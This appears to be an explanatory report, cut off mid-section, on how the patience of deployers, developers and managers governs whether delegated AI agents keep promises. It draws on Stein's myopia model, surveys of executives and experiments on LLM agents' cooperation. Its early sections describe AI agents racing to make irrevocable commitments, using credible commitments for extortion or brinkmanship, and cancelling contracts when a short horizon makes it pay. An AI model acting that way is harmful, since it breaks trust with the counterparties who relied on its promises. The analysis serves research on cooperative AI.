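# Short-term principals and the effective discount rate of delegated AI agents

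## Why patience matters for reputation, and whose patience it is

A delegated AI agent is an AI system that negotiates, trades or makes promises on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, whose instructions it follows. Anyone who deals with such an agent has to judge whether it will keep its promises. Economists' standard test for people and firms is that they will keep a promise if the future business that comes with a good reputation is worth more to them than the gain from breaking it. The comparison depends on their patience, meaning how much a gain or loss next year counts compared with one today. It is obvious whose patience matters when a shopkeeper makes a promise, but unclear when an AI agent does, because the software could go on trading indefinitely while the company that instructs it may care about nothing past the end of the quarter.

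Suppose a coffee-machine maker uses an AI agent to buy its pumps, and the agent has agreed to take a year's supply from one firm at a fixed price. A month later a rival offers the same pumps for much less, and the agent could cancel and save the company 5 (in units of, say, $100,000). Other suppliers would hear of it and from then on would want cash in advance and a margin for the risk, which would cost the company 1 every year. The coffee-machine maker is the agent's principal and also its deployer, meaning the principal who puts an agent to work and writes its instructions. A separate company, the developer, trained the underlying model and so is a second source of the agent's aims. Whether the agent cancels depends on how 5 now is weighed against 1 a year forever, and it is not obvious who decides that weighting.

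### The commitment race and the reply from reputation

Reputation is the usual answer to the worry that advanced AI systems bargaining with one another will enter a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the others must give way. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, since the other now has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. In Kokotajlo's more serious case, two AI systems each resolve, early and irrevocably, to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different rules for what counts as a fair share, so a demand that is reasonable by one rule is bullying by the other, and when they meet years later they end up at war. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may be more prone to this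 than people because they can bind themselves more firmly by changing their own code than a person can by making a vow.

Delegation gives the race a commercial motive. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the assistants that do best for their principals will be those that commit fastest and most firmly, possibly at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, since it supports extortion and brinkmanship as well as treaties and contracts. The pump buyer could enter the race in a small way by declaring that it will never pay more than last year's price, whatever the supplier does.

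The reply is that an agent with many partners still to meet will avoid ultimatums and broken deals, because a reputation for them drives partners away. Kokotajlo grants that reputation usually wins at ordinary stakes. Even a coldly calculating child will not hand over lunch money to a bully if that invites more bullying. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, argues more generally that an agent has a reason to keep its word where dealings repeat or outsiders can see its record. But if the stakes rise over time, the post adds, an agent gives up little by being honest in small matters, so its honesty there is weak evidence of how it will act in large ones. And in a contest where one party might eliminate the rest, nobody expects many future dealings. One reader objected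 that parties who see this coming can use their early dealings to split the big decision into many small ones, which seems right where they have the time.

Formal work on AI bargaining mostly does not yet address this exchange. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lets two AI systems make partial, conditional and delayed commitments, but its stated simplifications leave out reputational incentives and choices by the systems' developers. The reply depends on both. It also depends on patience, because future partners can restrain an agent only if whoever decides cares about the future in which those partners appear.

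### When a promise is worth keeping

Let *g* be the immediate gain from breaking a promise and *L* the loss in every later year. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later gain or loss counts for less than one today. A loss of *L* next year then has a present value of *L*/(1 + *r*), the same loss a year later *L*/(1 + *r*)², and so on. The endless series adds up to *L*/*r*. (A deposit of *L*/*r* at interest rate *r* pays out exactly *L* every year for ever, which is a quick way to see it.) So the decision-maker keeps the promise if

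*L* / *r* ≥ *g*.

For the pumps, *g* = 5 and *L* = 1. An owner who discounts at 10% values the loss at 1/0.10 = 10, twice the gain, and keeps the promise. An owner who discounts at 25% values it at 1/0.25 = 4, less than the gain, and cancels. Breaking the promise is profitable above a critical rate of *L*/*g*, here 20%.

Much of the literature instead uses the discount factor, 1/(1 + *r*), which is the present value of one unit received one period later. The promise holds if the discount factor is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*), which for the pumps is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) derives the same threshold for a personal AI agent that earns a bonus for careful work and loses all later bonuses after one verified failure. There, *g* is what the agent saves by slacking once, and *L* is what careful work would have earned it in each later period.

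A small change in the discount rate can decide whether the promise holds. Raising the rate from 19% to 21% lowers the value of the loss from 5.26 to 4.76, and the promise no longer holds. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn more generally of such abrupt changes, citing simulations of players on a social network where news of a betrayal travels from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions in the simulations changed gradually, the group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everybody to nobody. They conclude that repetition alone is a brittle foundation for cooperation.

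The argument so far assumes that partners will punish a breach. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a result that does not depend on choosing a convenient equilibrium. In its model, one long-lived player meets an endless series of partners, each of whom plays once and has seen all earlier play. The partners believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always behaves in the way it would most like to be known for. Then, as the player's discount factor approaches 1, its average payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would get if it could publicly commit to that behaviour.

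Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, explains why patience matters for reputation. Whenever the player behaves well after partners doubted it would, their belief that it is the committed type is multiplied by at least a fixed factor. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the player can surprise them only a limited number of times. Suppose partners start with a belief of 1% and offer good terms once they think a promise has an even chance of being kept. Each surprise then at least doubles their belief, so there can be at most six. If those six periods come first and the player earns nothing in them, it still secures 94% of the full value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 53% with 0.9 and less than 2% with 0.5.

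The result gives only limited support to the reply to the commitment race, because the reputation a player most wants may be one for toughness. In Wolitzky's opening example, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors and profits from being known to fight them all. Patience lets it build that reputation too. A patient pump buyer might likewise build a reputation for never improving an offer, unless suppliers can sell their pumps to other buyers. The guarantee can also fail when the partner is as patient as the player, as a large supplier may well be.

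Buyers' short memories matter less. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) shows that in a natural class of buyer–seller games, a patient seller can earn nearly as much as if it could commit to its actions in advance, even if each buyer sees only how many times the seller recently took each action. Online marketplaces provide similar information when they show recent ratings.

An early end to the game is more damaging. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) notes that play may stop before the initial period of low returns is over, in which case the player never benefits from building a good reputation. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), the long-lived player's discount factor is its patience multiplied by its chance of surviving to the next period. A patient company that expects a competitor to drive it out will therefore act like an impatient one. This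 makes it useful to speak of an effective discount rate, the rate that would explain a decision-maker's choices whether they result from impatience, pressure or risk of removal.

### Short horizons, shared losses and fast dealings

Suppose the purchasing manager at the coffee-machine maker has a hard horizon at the end of the quarter, and so counts nothing that happens after that date. Pressure from the share price can produce such a horizon, and so can a plan to sell the business along with its good name. Only 0.25 of the yearly loss of 1 falls within the quarter, against a gain of 5, so an agent that acts on the manager's terms cancels even if the manager does not discount at all within the quarter. An owner with no horizon would need a discount rate of 400% a year to value the losses at 0.25. Without any discounting, the horizon has to reach five years before the losses match the gain,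 and for somebody who discounts at 10% it has to reach eight.

A patient decision-maker may also break the promise if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the purchasing division keeps its own accounts, discounts at 10%, and bears 40% of the loss, while sister divisions bear the rest. It counts only 4 of the 10 lost, which is less than the 5 gained. To an outsider, the division looks the same as an owner who discounts at 25%. Because the division is not actually impatient, a longer bonus period would not change its decision, but making it bear at least half of the loss would be enough. To find out whether the division is patient, one could watch a decision whose later costs and benefits all fall on it. For example, a patient division would buy a machine that saves money slowly.

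Frequent trade and quick responses strengthen the incentive to keep the promise. AI agents can deal with their partners every day, and if partners respond at once and the loss is 1 a week, cancelling leads to a loss of about 13 within the quarter. Even the manager who cannot see past the quarter then keeps the promise. This depends on how much trade takes place within the quarter. If suppliers merely heard the news sooner while the loss stayed at 1 a year, the quarter's loss would be only 0.25. Partners also have to respond quickly. If they needed nine weeks to find out, only four weeks of losses would fall within the quarter, and cancelling would pay again. A fast agent therefore gives a good deal of protection to a firm that orders daily through it, but little to one that buys pumps once a year.

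### Agent, deployer or developer

The agent makes the choice, so its own patience is the natural place to start. Software does not age or retire, and there is some evidence that language models are more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports models' answers to a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group.

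That is less patience than it sounds. The questionnaire measures delay in days, and under its usual formula the models' discount rates make a reward one year away worth between 39% and 63% of its face value. Taken literally, either figure implies a first-year discount rate far above the 20% at which the pump promise fails, although answers about small sums may not carry over to a supply contract. The preference was also unstable. Reasoning before answering made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient.

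These answers may not express a preference at all. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it has no sense of time and no use for money, and that it answered by estimating how impatient people usually are. This is limited evidence, since models' accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong, but it fits the instability.

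A better argument against the agent is that it has nothing to lose. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), write that AI agents have "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake", so the threat of liability cannot deter them as it deters a broker or a lawyer. In the terms used above, the agent's own *L* is zero, so *L*/*r* is zero however low the discount rate. The agent's limitless future therefore gives it no reason of its own to keep the promise. This is true of present arrangements but could change. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), observe that identity and registration systems for AI agents do not yet exist, and they sketch two ways to build them. One would register each agent to an accountable person or company, which leaves the loss with the principal. The other would give agents legal personhood and assets that a court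 could seize, so an agent would have an *L* of its own.

For now the deployer bears the loss. The coffee-machine maker pays the higher prices and writes the agent's instructions, so it has a reason to care and a way to pass that concern on. Experiments suggest that this works. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed self-interested agents in games where helping a stranger means giving something up now and brings a benefit only if others hear about it. The agents could post public comments on each other's conduct. In one game, the researchers described the interactions either as ending after a known number of rounds or as continuing indefinitely, but stopped both versions at the same point. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode cooperated 100% of the time in the indefinite version and 1% of the time in the version with a known end, while OpenAI's o4-mini cooperated 95%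 and 5% of the time.

The two versions differed in their stated horizon, which was a hard horizon of the kind that undoes the pump promise. In a second game, cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit, here 1/5. The researchers set the factor at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and cooperation generally rose with it, most clearly among the reasoning models. These are older models, but newer ones also seem to take their horizon from the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. About half the time, the small model they studied most closely picked the sum that would arrive too late, because its choice depended on the position of the options in the question. The frontier models picked the sum that met the deadline 95–100%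 of the time.

Still, an agent that follows stated patience does not necessarily follow the deployer's real patience. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities, and the deployer can choose only the stated one. Hadfield and Koh likewise expect principals to pick their agents' preferences for strategic advantage, as in the old advice to send a negotiator less desperate for a deal than oneself. An owner who discounts at 25% might want an agent that behaves as if the rate were 10%, because suppliers who trust the agent will offer better terms today. This works only if suppliers can see the instructions and have reason to believe the owner will not rewrite them when the cheaper pumps appear. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same problem for delegates in general.

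The developer's patience arguably counts too, because an agent's conduct depends on more than its instructions. Cheong and colleagues stress that the company that trains a model, the firms that host it and build products on it, and the user who writes the prompt all shape the result, so that it becomes unclear who the principal is. The developer also has a larger reputation to protect than any single deployer. If suppliers learn that agents built on a certain model walk away from contracts, they may distrust every agent built on it. The coffee-machine maker counts a loss of 1 a year, but the developer could face a loss spread over all its customers. This gives it a reason to train its models to keep promises in a way that no deployer can switch off. However, customers may prefer agents that get them the cheap pumps, and a developer that fears being displaced by a competitor may not look far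 ahead itself.

Zhu and colleagues' results are slight evidence of such a habit. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 95% of the time when the game had no stated end and 84% of the time when it had one, although its instructions were to look after its own interests. The researchers call this irrational over-cooperation. One would expect this behavior if training had set a minimum standard for the agent's conduct, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

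An experimenter could find out whose patience governs an agent's conduct by varying the candidates separately. They could give the same model to two deployers, one who discounts at 10% and one at 25%, and let each write the instructions. If the agent keeps the pump contract for the patient deployer and cancels it for the other, the deployer's patience governs. If it does the same for both, the experimenter could keep the instructions and substitute another developer's model. A change in conduct would then point to training. The agent's own patience is the hardest to isolate, because whatever patience a model shows without instructions also came from training. The cleanest evidence would come from an agent with something of its own at stake, such as a deposit it forfeits on a breach or a record that follows it from one deployer to the next. If changing the size of that stake changed its conduct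 while the model, deployer and instructions stayed the same, the agent's own future would partly explain its conduct.

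## Stein's model of managers who watch the share price

When a company deploys an agent, a manager writes its instructions, and the manager may look less far ahead than the owners do. The share price is often blamed for this. Managers whose pay or job depends on the price may give up more valuable later results for better results now, which economists call short-termism or managerial myopia. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers sacrifice the future to inflate current profit even though investors see through it. The model refutes an argument many economists used in the 1980s to dismiss the complaint about share prices. They argued that investors are hard to fool for long, so a manager who harms the company to inflate this year's profit will only bring the share price down.

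### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Earnings in the model have a permanent part and a transitory part. The permanent part changes a little each year, and those changes last, as when the coffee-machine maker wins a hotel chain as a regular customer. The transitory part is noise that disappears by the next year, such as one unusually large order. Neither investors nor the manager can see the parts separately, so investors forecast from a weighted average of past earnings. The weight on the latest year, α₀, is close to 0 if earnings are mostly noise and close to 1 if most changes last. It is 0.3 when the variance of the permanent changes is about 13% of the variance of the noise.

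With that weight, if earnings are unexpectedly higher by 1, the forecast for every later year rises by 0.3. At a discount rate of 10%, this stream is worth 0.3/0.10 = 3, so the share price rises by 3. This makes even a small one-off boost to earnings attractive to anyone about to sell.

The manager can produce such a boost by what Stein calls borrowing from next year's earnings, which means skipping spending that investors cannot tell apart from ordinary running costs. Examples are extra attention to clients, which would win their loyalty later, and low prices that would build market share. Borrowing *b* adds *b* to this year's earnings and takes *c*(*b*) from next year's. The manager cuts the least valuable spending first. That spending would have returned just *r*, so the first unit borrowed takes 1 + *r* from next year's earnings, and each further unit takes more. The company is therefore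 worth most if the manager borrows nothing.

The company pays out everything it earns as dividends. The manager starts the year owning shares, collects the dividend, sells a fraction π of the shares at the current price and keeps the rest. The model includes no specific reason for the sale, but the manager may need cash or face a takeover that would force a sale, or the company may have to issue new shares soon.

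Take *r* = 10%, α₀ = 0.3 and π = 0.05, and consider the last unit that the manager borrows. It adds 1 to the dividend and 3 to the share price, of which the manager collects 5%, so it brings in 1.15. Next year it costs *c*′(*b*), the slope of the cost at that point. The manager bears this on the 95% of shares still in hand and discounts it by a year, which makes 0.95 × *c*′(*b*)/1.10. Borrowing stops where the two are equal. In symbols,

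1 + πα₀/*r* = (1 − π)*c*′(*b*)/(1 + *r*),

and rearranging gives

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα₀/*r*].

With these numbers *c*′(*b*) is 1.33. The manager will reduce this year's earnings for a project that pays off in a year only if it returns at least 33%, although the owners would accept 10%. Most of the gap comes from the effect on forecasts, because the required return would be 16% if investors ignored current earnings.

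### Why managers do it although investors see through it

Investors in the model know all this and correct for it. Suppose the company would naturally earn 10 a share every year, and its manager routinely borrows 2. If the cost of each further unit rises in a straight line from 1.10 to 1.33, repaying the 2 takes about 2.43. In a typical year, earnings therefore gain 2 from new borrowing and lose 2.43 to repayment, so the company reports 9.57, less than the 10 it would report if the manager had never borrowed. Investors reverse the calculation and correctly infer natural earnings of 10. They also correctly price the shares at 95.7 instead of 100, because the borrowing reduces what the company actually earns.

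If the manager stops borrowing for a year, reported earnings drop to 7.57. Investors cannot see that the borrowing has stopped, so they make their usual correction and infer natural earnings of 8. The price falls by 6. The manager loses 2 in dividends and 0.30 on the shares sold but saves a repayment worth 2.10 today, for a net loss of 0.20 a share. The manager would borrow even if investors expected no borrowing, because the first unit would bring in 1.15 and cost 0.95.

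Stein compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects both confess although both would do better if both kept quiet. Here the best outcome is for the manager not to inflate earnings and for investors not to suspect inflation, but it cannot last because the manager would exploit their trust. The comparison is a little loose, since buyers of the shares pay a fair price either way and the existing owners bear the loss. Economists call the manager's behaviour signal jamming. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, describes the same behaviour in employees, who take unobserved actions to influence what employers learn about them, and so their future wages.

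### From earnings to promises

Keeping a promise is also a kind of investment that investors can easily miss. The coffee-machine maker that honours its pump contract gives up 5 now and avoids a loss of 1 a year, a return of 20%. Stein does not apply the model to reputation, and the extension that follows is this report's own.

Suppose investors see the extra 5 in this year's earnings but not the damage to the company's name. Cancelling then brings the manager *g* directly and a further πα₀*g*/*r* through the share price. The later losses fall only on the shares the manager keeps, so they count for (1 − π)*L*/*r*. The manager keeps the promise if

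[(1 − π)/(1 + πα₀/*r*)] · *L*/*r* ≥ *g*.

This is the promise-keeping condition for an ordinary owner, with every future loss multiplied by the factor in square brackets. The table shows how the factor falls as the fraction sold rises, with *r* and α₀ as before.

| Fraction of shares sold (π) | Required return on a one-year project | Weight on every future loss | Value today of losing 1 a year | Promise worth 5 to break |
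|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 10.0 | kept |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.83 | 8.3 | kept |
| 0.2 | 120% | 0.50 | 5.0 | break-even |
| 0.3 | 199% | 0.37 | 3.7 | broken |

At π = 0.05 the manager turns down projects that return 30% in a year but keeps a promise that returns only 20%, because the pressure reduces the value of every future loss by the same 17%, however far off the loss is. For a loss that comes entirely next year, that reduction is equivalent to discounting at 33%. For a permanent loss, it lowers the value from 10 to 8.3, which is equivalent to discounting at only 12%. An owner who really discounted at 33% would value the permanent loss at 3 and break the promise. A high hurdle rate for quick projects is therefore poor evidence that a company will break its promises to suppliers.

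A one-off reduction of this kind also makes the manager inconsistent over time. At π = 0.3, the manager cancels if a cheap offer turns up today, but wants the company to refuse an offer that will turn up next year, because the gain and the losses are then both in the future and the factor applies to both. When next year comes, the manager cancels. The manager may therefore make suppliers a sincere promise and later break it. Such a manager would have reason to accept a penalty clause in advance, or to give the purchasing agent instructions that nobody can rewrite when the offer arrives.

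Caramp, Kozlowski and Teeple (2022), in *Liquidity and Investment in General Equilibrium*, find the same pattern, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with a different cause. Trading shares is costly in their model, so owners who are about to sell want cash as dividends now, and the company always prefers to wait until next year to start investing more. The trading costs reduce the total amount of capital if the company cannot bind itself to a plan, but hardly affect it if it can. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, derives similar preference reversals from mispriced shares, in companies that shareholders run themselves. In both accounts the owners are the impatient ones, so replacing the manager would not remove the impatience.

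The extension keeps the simplifying assumption that each year the manager acts as if this year's sale were the last, which Stein concedes is slightly inconsistent. A manager who kept selling would care even less about a permanent loss, because the share price would take several years to reflect it fully. The factors in the table may therefore understate the pressure.

The manager has less reason to break the promise if investors can find out. If they saw the cancellation and understood it, the shares would lose 10 at once, and the manager would keep the promise whatever fraction was for sale. At π = 0.3, even a one-in-three chance that investors learn the truth before the sale is enough to make the manager keep it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, by Froot, Perold and Stein, gives three preconditions for the problem: managers must care about the current price,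 shareholders must be worse than managers at telling useful spending from waste, and the price must respond to current profits. The second condition concerns visibility, and a pump contract can easily meet it because few investors follow the terms on which a company buys its parts.

### Jensen's objection

Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, complains that people confuse short-sighted managers with short-sighted markets. He accepts that some managers are short-sighted, either because they own little stock and earn bonuses on accounting profit, or because they do not understand what moves share prices. But he argues that the market looks far ahead. Investors pay high prices for start-ups with low current earnings, such as the biotechnology company Genentech. Outside the oil industry, share prices rise when companies announce more capital spending and fall when they announce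 less. A US Securities and Exchange Commission study of 324 firms found that prices also rise when firms announce higher research spending, and that firms with large research budgets were no more likely to become takeover targets. On this view, a manager who wants a high share price has a strong incentive to invest.

Stein accepts that the market is rational but denies that managers therefore invest enough. If managers approve only projects that return at least 33%, each 1 they spend is worth at least 1.33/1.10 = 1.21, so the shares should rise by at least 0.21 per 1 spent when a project is announced. Managers with the correct hurdle of 10% would also announce projects that add nothing, so the average rise is larger when managers are more short-sighted.

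I think this fully answers the evidence from announcements, but if share prices can rise even when companies invest too little, rising prices cannot show that they invest too little. Accounting data also best cover investment in factories and machines, which managers in the model would cut last because investors can see it. Stein admits that direct tests may be difficult. An indirect test is whether companies invest differently when investors are better informed. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) collected the horizons of companies' investments from regulatory filings and found that companies with long projects invest more when investors' long-term forecasts are more informative. The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price, as one would expect from the model.

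Jensen wants managers to own more stock, while in the model their concern for the share price causes the damage. The two positions conflict much less if managers cannot sell their stock soon. π is the fraction sold soon, not the size of the holding, so a manager with a large holding and no way to sell it has the owners' hurdle of 10%. Froot and colleagues accordingly recommend tying pay to the share price over a long period.

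Jensen later moved some way towards the critics' view. *Just Say No to Wall Street* (Jensen 2010), which describes work with Joseph Fuller, argues that executives destroy value when they publish earnings forecasts and then run the company to meet them. It recommends that they stop publishing forecasts and explain the company's strategy and risks instead. In the signal-jamming model, stopping the forecasts would achieve little, because investors would still draw conclusions from earnings. Explaining strategy and risks could help if it let investors see what the spending was for.

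### Takeovers and start-ups

An earlier paper, *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988), attributes the pressure to corporate raiders. Shareholders with imperfect information may mistake a temporary dip in earnings for a lasting one. If they do, the shares become too cheap, and a raider can buy the company for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this protect current profit. How far they go depends on what shareholders believe, how much the raiders know and how badly the managers want to keep control.

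If we read π in the later model as the yearly chance of a takeover, we can roughly estimate its size. Froot and colleagues report that about 10% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, were bought during the 1980s in deals that began as hostile, or about 1% a year. At π = 0.01, the required return on a one-year project is 14%, and the loss from cancelling the pump contract is still worth 9.6. So even in a decade known for hostile takeovers, the average risk was too small to undo the promise. But some companies faced a much higher risk than average, and managers may fear a bid even if none comes.

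A takeover can also lead directly to broken promises, because the new owners did not make them. Jensen reports that *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) attributes part of the profit in takeovers to breaking long-term understandings with employees, and points to wage cuts after airline mergers. Jensen replies that deregulation and cheap new competitors made those cuts inevitable. He also cites a study of Michigan firms in which wages and employment were higher after acquisitions than one would otherwise expect, though most of those firms were small.

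Managers of start-ups face less of the pressure in the model. A start-up's value may rest on a product that does not exist yet, so current earnings predict little and α₀ is close to 0. At π = 0.2 and α₀ = 0, the required return on a one-year project is 38%, compared with 120% at α₀ = 0.3, and the pump promise holds comfortably. This is also why Genentech's high share price is weak evidence of how the market treats a mature company. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about high-tech start-ups, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive," which suggests that the protection may end abruptly once a start-up becomes profitable.

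It may also end when a mature company takes over the start-up and reports their combined earnings as one figure. The semiconductor maker Analog Devices avoided this by investing in outside high-technology firms, whose losses did not appear in its own income statement until new accounting rules required it in 1985. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. Stein presents the case as suggestive, which seems right for evidence from one company. Analog also reported these losses on a separate line, so investors could have allowed for them.

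### Cuts as a sign of strength

Investors learn nothing from signal jamming, because every manager does it and everybody expects it. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, a 2022 working paper revised in June 2026, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu argue that investors can learn from some cuts to research and development (R&D). Suppose a company's share price has fallen and only its manager knows that the trouble will pass. Cutting R&D lifts reported earnings. A company in lasting trouble has weaker earnings and would suffer more from the cut, so it can't easily match the first company's results. Good earnings then help investors tell the two apart.

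To test this, the researchers needed price falls that had nothing to do with the companies. They used the US mutual fund scandal of 2003, in which regulators accused 25 fund families of illegal trading. Clients withdrew their money, which forced the funds to sell shares and put pressure on the share prices of the companies they owned. Among 81,574 quarterly observations from 2000 to 2006, companies with high exposure to these funds were 24.9 percentage points more likely to cut R&D and match analysts' forecasts or beat them by at most a cent. The average rate was 11.2%.

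In the highly exposed group, companies with this combination had share returns 0.9% higher over the three days around the announcement, after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise. This does not fit well with a pure signal-jamming account, in which investors have already allowed for the cuts and should react only to the surprise. For at least two years afterwards, these companies did better than similar ones that had missed their forecasts. Their R&D spending was lower than the comparison companies' for two quarters and later recovered.

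These results show that some companies that cut R&D under pressure are healthy, but not that cutting was good for them. The comparison firms had missed their forecasts and may simply have been weaker, and in the paper's model the cut still sacrifices worthwhile investment. The study also supports part of the older theory. In 2004 the SEC began requiring some funds to disclose their holdings more often. Companies in which those funds held large stakes then became more likely to reach forecasts by cutting R&D, and the scandal affected them more strongly. Aghamolla and colleagues conclude that concern for the current share price amplifies the signalling.

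A broken promise is harder to read as a sign of strength than a cut in research. A company can restore a research budget after two quarters, but suppliers who have started asking for cash in advance may keep doing so for years. A company with many good years ahead probably also loses more from its suppliers' distrust than one in decline, because it will buy more pumps. If investors did hear that a company had broken a contract, they would have reason to suspect that it did not expect to need its suppliers for long.

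## Quarterly earnings targets and the 2026 plan for twice-yearly reports

American listed companies report their profits every three months, and financial analysts publish forecasts of what each company will earn. The average forecast becomes a target because a company's share price may drop the same day if its earnings fall a cent a share short. Stein's account of managers who watch the share price implies that executives will give up later profits to reach such a target, and that those about to sell shares will give up the most. Economists have tested this with surveys, spending records and comparisons between companies. The issue became a policy question again in May 2026, when the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year, partly in the hope that managers would look further ahead.

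### What executives admit to

The best-known evidence comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% admitted that they would sacrifice economic value to smooth earnings, including 52% who would accept a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. The survey also found that 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it made the company miss the analysts' forecast for the current quarter.

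A decision that costs a company little can still destroy all of a supplier's trust in it. Cancelling the pump contract loses a net 5 for owners who discount at 10%. If the coffee-machine maker is worth 1,000, that is half a percent of its value, and an executive could honestly call it a small sacrifice.

The survey also asked what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Four in five executives said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fewer than one in ten said it would change an accounting assumption. Owners would be better off with the reverse, since an accounting change moves profit between periods on paper, while skipped maintenance wears out machines. John Graham told Duke's Fuqua School of Business that the preference surprised the researchers. One likely reason for it is that the survey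 took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives could lose their careers over an aggressive accounting choice but not over a smaller maintenance budget.

People rarely exaggerate conduct that makes them look bad, so the share of executives who would do these things is probably not much lower than the survey suggests. The survey doesn't measure how often they do them, because the questions were hypothetical and a company comfortably on course for its forecast has no reason to cut anything. Some of the executives may also have been right to protect the target. Graham and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the severe market reaction when a company misses, and an owner who has to sell next month would want the manager to avoid that reaction.

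### Spending near a forecast and before a share sale

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for cuts in research spending by comparing the accounts of companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts with those of companies that just missed. Companies a cent apart should be much alike, but research spending grew more slowly at those that just met the forecast, and they later produced less innovation. Managers who just missed the forecast earned less, which gives managers a personal reason to cut research.

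Some companies reached the forecast because they cut research, which is the behaviour Terry wanted to detect. Which side of the forecast a company landed on was therefore not random. The comparison is good evidence that some companies cut research to reach the target, but it cannot by itself measure how much an average company cuts in an average year.

Terry estimated the total effect using a model of the whole economy fitted to the data. In the model, earnings targets restrain managers who would otherwise spend the company's money for their own benefit, so owners gain from setting targets even though they distort research. Terry estimated that the targets slow economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which lowers welfare by about 1%. If owners want the targets, the pressure on the manager is part of what the principal has chosen, and it would be wrong to describe the owners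 as patient and the manager as the only source of impatience.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) tested the part of Stein's model that concerns share sales. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they cannot sell for several years. When these vest, the executive becomes free to sell them and has much more reason to care about the share price that quarter, so π in the model rises. The usual problem with comparing patient and impatient managers is that the impatient ones may also be short of good projects. Companies set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to coincide with such a shortage.

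In quarters when more equity vested, research and capital spending grew more slowly, and companies gave more optimistic earnings guidance. The researchers' 2013 working paper compared chief executives at the upper and lower quartiles of vesting equity. At the upper quartile, the growth of research spending was lower by 0.11% of the company's total assets, or 37% of its average growth. Companies with more vesting equity were also more likely to beat the forecast narrowly. Investors reacted less to those narrow successes, which suggests that they partly saw through them, as Stein's investors do.

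Of these studies, this one is the most convincing about whose patience counts. The company, its owners and its opportunities stay roughly the same from one quarter to the next, while its conduct changes with when one executive's equity vests. A quarter of slower research spending might still be harmless if the company caught up later, but there is evidence from other kinds of decisions that vesting can do lasting damage. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, found that companies buy back more of their own shares and announce more takeovers when equity vests, and that shareholders earn lower returns over the following years.

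### The discount rates companies use

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) measures companies' discount rates directly, using the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors. These rates were typically several percentage points above the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders demand for their money. As the cost of capital fell over the past two decades, companies lowered their discount rates by much less, so the gap widened.

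Suppose a company requires a 15% return although its investors would accept 9%. The effect on the pump promise depends on the source of the gap. If managers discount everything at 15%, the permanent loss of 1 a year is worth 1/0.15 = 6.7. If the whole gap comes from share-price pressure, as in Stein's model, every future loss counts for 1.09/1.15, or 95%, of its value to the owners, and the permanent loss is worth 95% of 11.1, or 10.5. The company keeps the promise in both cases, but in the first its discount rate is only five points below the critical rate of 20%.

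The gap is weak evidence of quarterly pressure. A company may set a high required return because its managers have time for only a few projects, because project teams submit overly optimistic forecasts, or because it has few competitors and little need to invest. The gap also widened in years when the reporting calendar did not change.

### Listed and unlisted companies

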